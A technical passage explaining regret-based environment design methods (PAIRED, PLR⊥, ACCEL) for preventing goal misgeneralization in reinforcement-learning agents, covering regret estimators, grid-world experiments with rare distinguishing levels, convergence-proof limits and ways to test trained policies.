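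Estimators that use a value network have further problems. According to *TRACED* (2025), MaxMC uses the highest undiscounted return, whereas the network predicts discounted returns. A mouse that always follows the shortest route has zero regret in every maze. But with γ at 0.99 and perfect predictions, its average MaxMC score is about 0.21 on a 50-step route and 0.02 on a 5-step route. The adversary would therefore prefer the longer maze, even though the mouse has mastered both.

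Rutherford and colleagues tested how these scores behave for a trained agent in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses laser range readings to find its way around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with learnability, a measure that favours levels the agent solves about half the time. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered ranked alongside those it could still learn from. The researchers suspect the cause is the value network, which has to predict returns from a very limited view of the surroundings.

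They conclude that the common estimators track success rate rather than regret. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since the analysis compares scores with success rates for one agent in one environment and doesn't calculate true regret. But if success is worth 1 and a level is solvable, regret is roughly one minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success leads the adversary to favour levels with low regret.

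Their test with a measure close to true regret, the agent's failure rate on solvable levels, supports this diagnosis. The measure did about as well as learnability when only solvable levels could be chosen, but poorly when unsolvable levels were included, because those always have the highest failure rate. A useful estimator therefore has to distinguish hard levels from impossible ones, which is difficult to do from the agent's failures.

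Researchers are still looking for better estimators of regret. *TRACED* proposes one that accounts for transitions between states, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also aims to improve the estimate.

### Replaying and editing levels

Even if regret is computed exactly, the adversary has to find the worst levels among an enormous number. PAIRED builds levels with a trained network, while prioritised level replay draws on a store of high-scoring levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* notes that the original version of prioritised level replay has no robustness guarantee, and modifies the method so that it has one at equilibrium.

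The original version trains the agent both on stored levels and on new random ones. The robust version, PLR⊥, trains only on stored levels. This matters for the theory because the equilibrium proof requires the agent's policy to be a best response to the adversary's distribution, and an agent that also trains on random levels is responding to a mixture. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, PLR⊥ repeats these steps:

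1. In about two rounds out of three, draw a batch of new levels from a random generator and run the agent on them without training it.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each new level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. In the remaining rounds, draw a batch from the store, favouring levels with high estimated regret and levels that the agent hasn't tried recently.
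4. Train the agent on that batch and update the estimates.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds a step after each round of training. It makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, for instance by adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting point. It then runs the agent on the copies and keeps those with high estimated regret. If the mouse fails in one unusual maze, the store can soon hold hundreds of similar ones.

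Neither procedure ensures that training reaches an equilibrium. PLR⊥ can replay only levels that the random generator has produced, and its estimates go out of date as the agent changes. Monette and colleagues observe that replay methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels, which PLR⊥ leaves out.

Rare levels are especially hard to find. Suppose one generated level in 100,000 would reveal that a mouse is ignoring the cheese. A run of 200 million training steps, at 128 steps per attempt, covers about 1.6 million levels. ACCEL draws about that many new levels during such a run, and PLR⊥ about twice as many, so ACCEL would draw only about 16 of the revealing levels and PLR⊥ about 31. A regret estimate of 0 on any of these could waste the chance to train on it.

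### Experiments with rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether these methods prevent goal misgeneralization in three grid worlds with 13-by-13 mazes: Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze contains a dish as well as the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The two goals lead to the same behaviour when the dish and cheese are in the same place, but when they are apart, reaching the dish first ends the episode without a reward. In Keys and Chests, ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

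The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. The baseline was domain randomisation, which trains on this fixed mixture with the maximum expected value (MEV) objective. They compared it with PLR⊥ and ACCEL, running each with the exact solver and with the max-latest estimator. After training, they tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

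To learn the right goal, the baseline needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With fewer, its agents still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when α was 1%, whereas the baseline needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. The adversary trained the agent on a much higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied, as the theory predicts, except with the max-latest estimator in Keys and Chests.

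A more powerful adversary helps only if its regret estimates are good enough. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than the baseline. When a maze has only three chests, a mouse is unlikely to open several by luck, so the highest recorded return stays low, and so does the estimated regret. Lucky successes are much more common in levels with ten chests, so the adversary prioritised the wrong levels. Editing then filled the store with copies of them. PLR⊥ had the same poor estimates but suffered less because it doesn't edit levels.

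The kind of edit also matters. In the main experiments, edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when α was 0 the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find. In a variant where the last edit could move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimator. In another variant, the last edit reset each copy to the generator's original mixture, so most copies of a distinguishing level became ordinary again. This variant was less robust than the version in the main experiments.

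Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended the baseline's training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps, to test whether rare levels would eventually have enough effect for it to catch up. The extension also made up for a difference in running time, since regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware because the agent has to attempt levels without learning from them. When one level in a thousand was distinguishing, the baseline gradually learned the right goal. When distinguishing levels were rarer, the extra training helped less and less, and the baseline never became as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million steps. The test covered one environment, with three training runs per setting, but the baseline had done best in that environment.

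The baseline's thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to encourage the proxy goal. With one marker for each, all the methods, including the baseline, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish markers made the baseline much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The regret-based methods therefore have the largest advantage when the agent is already biased towards the wrong goal.

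### What the convergence proofs cover

PAIRED's theorem assumes an equilibrium and gives no reason to expect training to reach one. Monette and colleagues argue that it usually won't. A game between two neural networks lacks the linear structure that makes a game over a small table of policies and levels well behaved. For each player, a small change to the parameters can help while a larger one hurts, and there are few theoretical guarantees for games of this kind.

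The method replaces the network that builds levels with a list of probabilities, one for each stored level. This change and the reward for spreading its choices together give the adversary a single best response to any policy, which gradient steps can find reliably. The agent's optimisation problem remains as irregular as before.

The convergence theorem has several conditions:

- The set of levels is finite and doesn't change during training, episodes have a limited length, and rewards are bounded.
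- The policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, and its action probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters.
- The adversary gives every level at least some minimum probability.
- Both players use unbiased estimates of their gradients, and the adversary's step size is much larger than the agent's.

Under these conditions, for any chosen tolerance, training eventually produces at least one policy at which the slope of the objective, measured against the adversary's best response, is smaller than that tolerance. The bound on the number of training steps grows as the fourth power of the inverse tolerance, so halving a small tolerance multiplies the bound by about 16. Doubling the episode length can multiply it by about 64, because the bound contains the cube of a quantity that grows roughly with the square of the length.

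A small slope doesn't imply a small regret. Suppose the agent can see that the bridge is up and crosses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a parameter of its network. Its regret on level A is 0.8(1 − p), and the slope of this regret with respect to x has magnitude 0.8p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, the slope is about 0.0008, so the policy passes a test with a tolerance of 0.001 even though it almost never crosses and its regret is nearly 0.8. Setting a minimum probability for each action doesn't remove the problem, because the slope can still be tiny when p is close to that minimum.

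The theorem also guarantees only that some policy reached during training has a small slope, and this may not be the last policy. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final policy to future work. Their estimate of regret uses the highest return from any single run as b(θ). This is correct if nothing on the level happens by chance, but on the level where every action gives a random reward of 1 or 0, the estimated regret is again 0.5 instead of 0.

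The practical version of the algorithm departs from these assumptions because doing so improved performance. In most experiments, it refreshes the store with newly generated levels throughout training and trains the agent with a standard algorithm that the proof doesn't cover. The results again suggest that estimating regret is the main difficulty. In Minigrid, a maze benchmark where exact regret is available, the version that used regret did far better than every other method on the solvable levels where each method's agents did worst. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder benchmark where regret has to be estimated, the method clearly beat earlier ones only when it scored levels by learnability.

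### Checking a trained policy

Because neither the theorems nor the training procedure certifies the result, a designer has to examine the policy itself. Showing that its maximum regret is large is much easier than showing that it is small. For any level θ and any allowed policy π′,

V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ) ≤ G(π;θ) ≤ max over all levels of G(π;·)

If another policy does better than the trained policy on any level, the difference in expected return is a lower bound on the trained policy's maximum regret. The better policy could come from a search program, another trained agent or a person steering the mouse by hand, and it only has to work on that one level. For example, if γ is 0.999, a ten-step route to the cheese earns about 0.99. If someone finds such a route in a maze where the trained mouse never reaches the cheese, the mouse's maximum regret is at least 0.99.

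When the policy observes the level, M is 0, so this also shows how far the policy is from being an MMER policy. When the level is hidden, some of the regret may be unavoidable, so the designer also needs an upper bound on M. The largest regret of any other policy would provide one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this kind of check in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Some agents that did well overall failed to collect the cheese at certain positions. If a route to the cheese exists, such a failure proves that the agent's maximum regret is large. Because the set is so small, a designer could calculate the maximum regret over it by comparing the solver's best return with the agent's average return on each level.

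An upper bound on regret over the full set of levels requires the same comparison on every level, or a proof that covers them all. An upper limit on the best return can replace its exact value if the limit is reasonably tight. In a maze, for example, the mouse's path to the cheese is at least as long as the number of rows plus columns between them, which gives a quick upper limit on the best return. But if walls seal the cheese off from the mouse, the best return is 0 while this limit would be close to 1, so a perfect policy would appear to have a large regret.

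Testing random levels can't replace the full comparison. If an agent has no failures on 10,000 random levels, a designer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of levels drawn the same way. With 3 × 10²⁹ equally likely mazes, the agent could still fail on about 9 × 10²⁵ of them, with a regret close to 1 on each. If the mouse's preference for the corner shows up in only one level in 100,000, a test of 10,000 levels has less than a 10% chance of including such a level.

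An agent's worst results are more informative than its average, but they may partly reflect bad luck in the first ten attempts at each level. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level would still succeed in six or fewer of those attempts on about 130 levels out of 10,000. Only a new test would show that those levels are no harder for it than the rest. Rutherford and colleagues correct for this by retesting each agent on its worst levels. Their final figure is an average over that group, so the result on the single worst level could be much lower.

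A more demanding check is to stop training the agent and let an adversary search for levels where its regret is high. Any such level raises the lower bound on the agent's maximum regret, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such level exists. The search should use a different estimator from the one used in training, ideally an exact solver, because the same estimator can repeat its errors. For example, if the agent never solved some type of level in training, the highest-return estimator gave those levels a regret of 0 and would do so again in the test.
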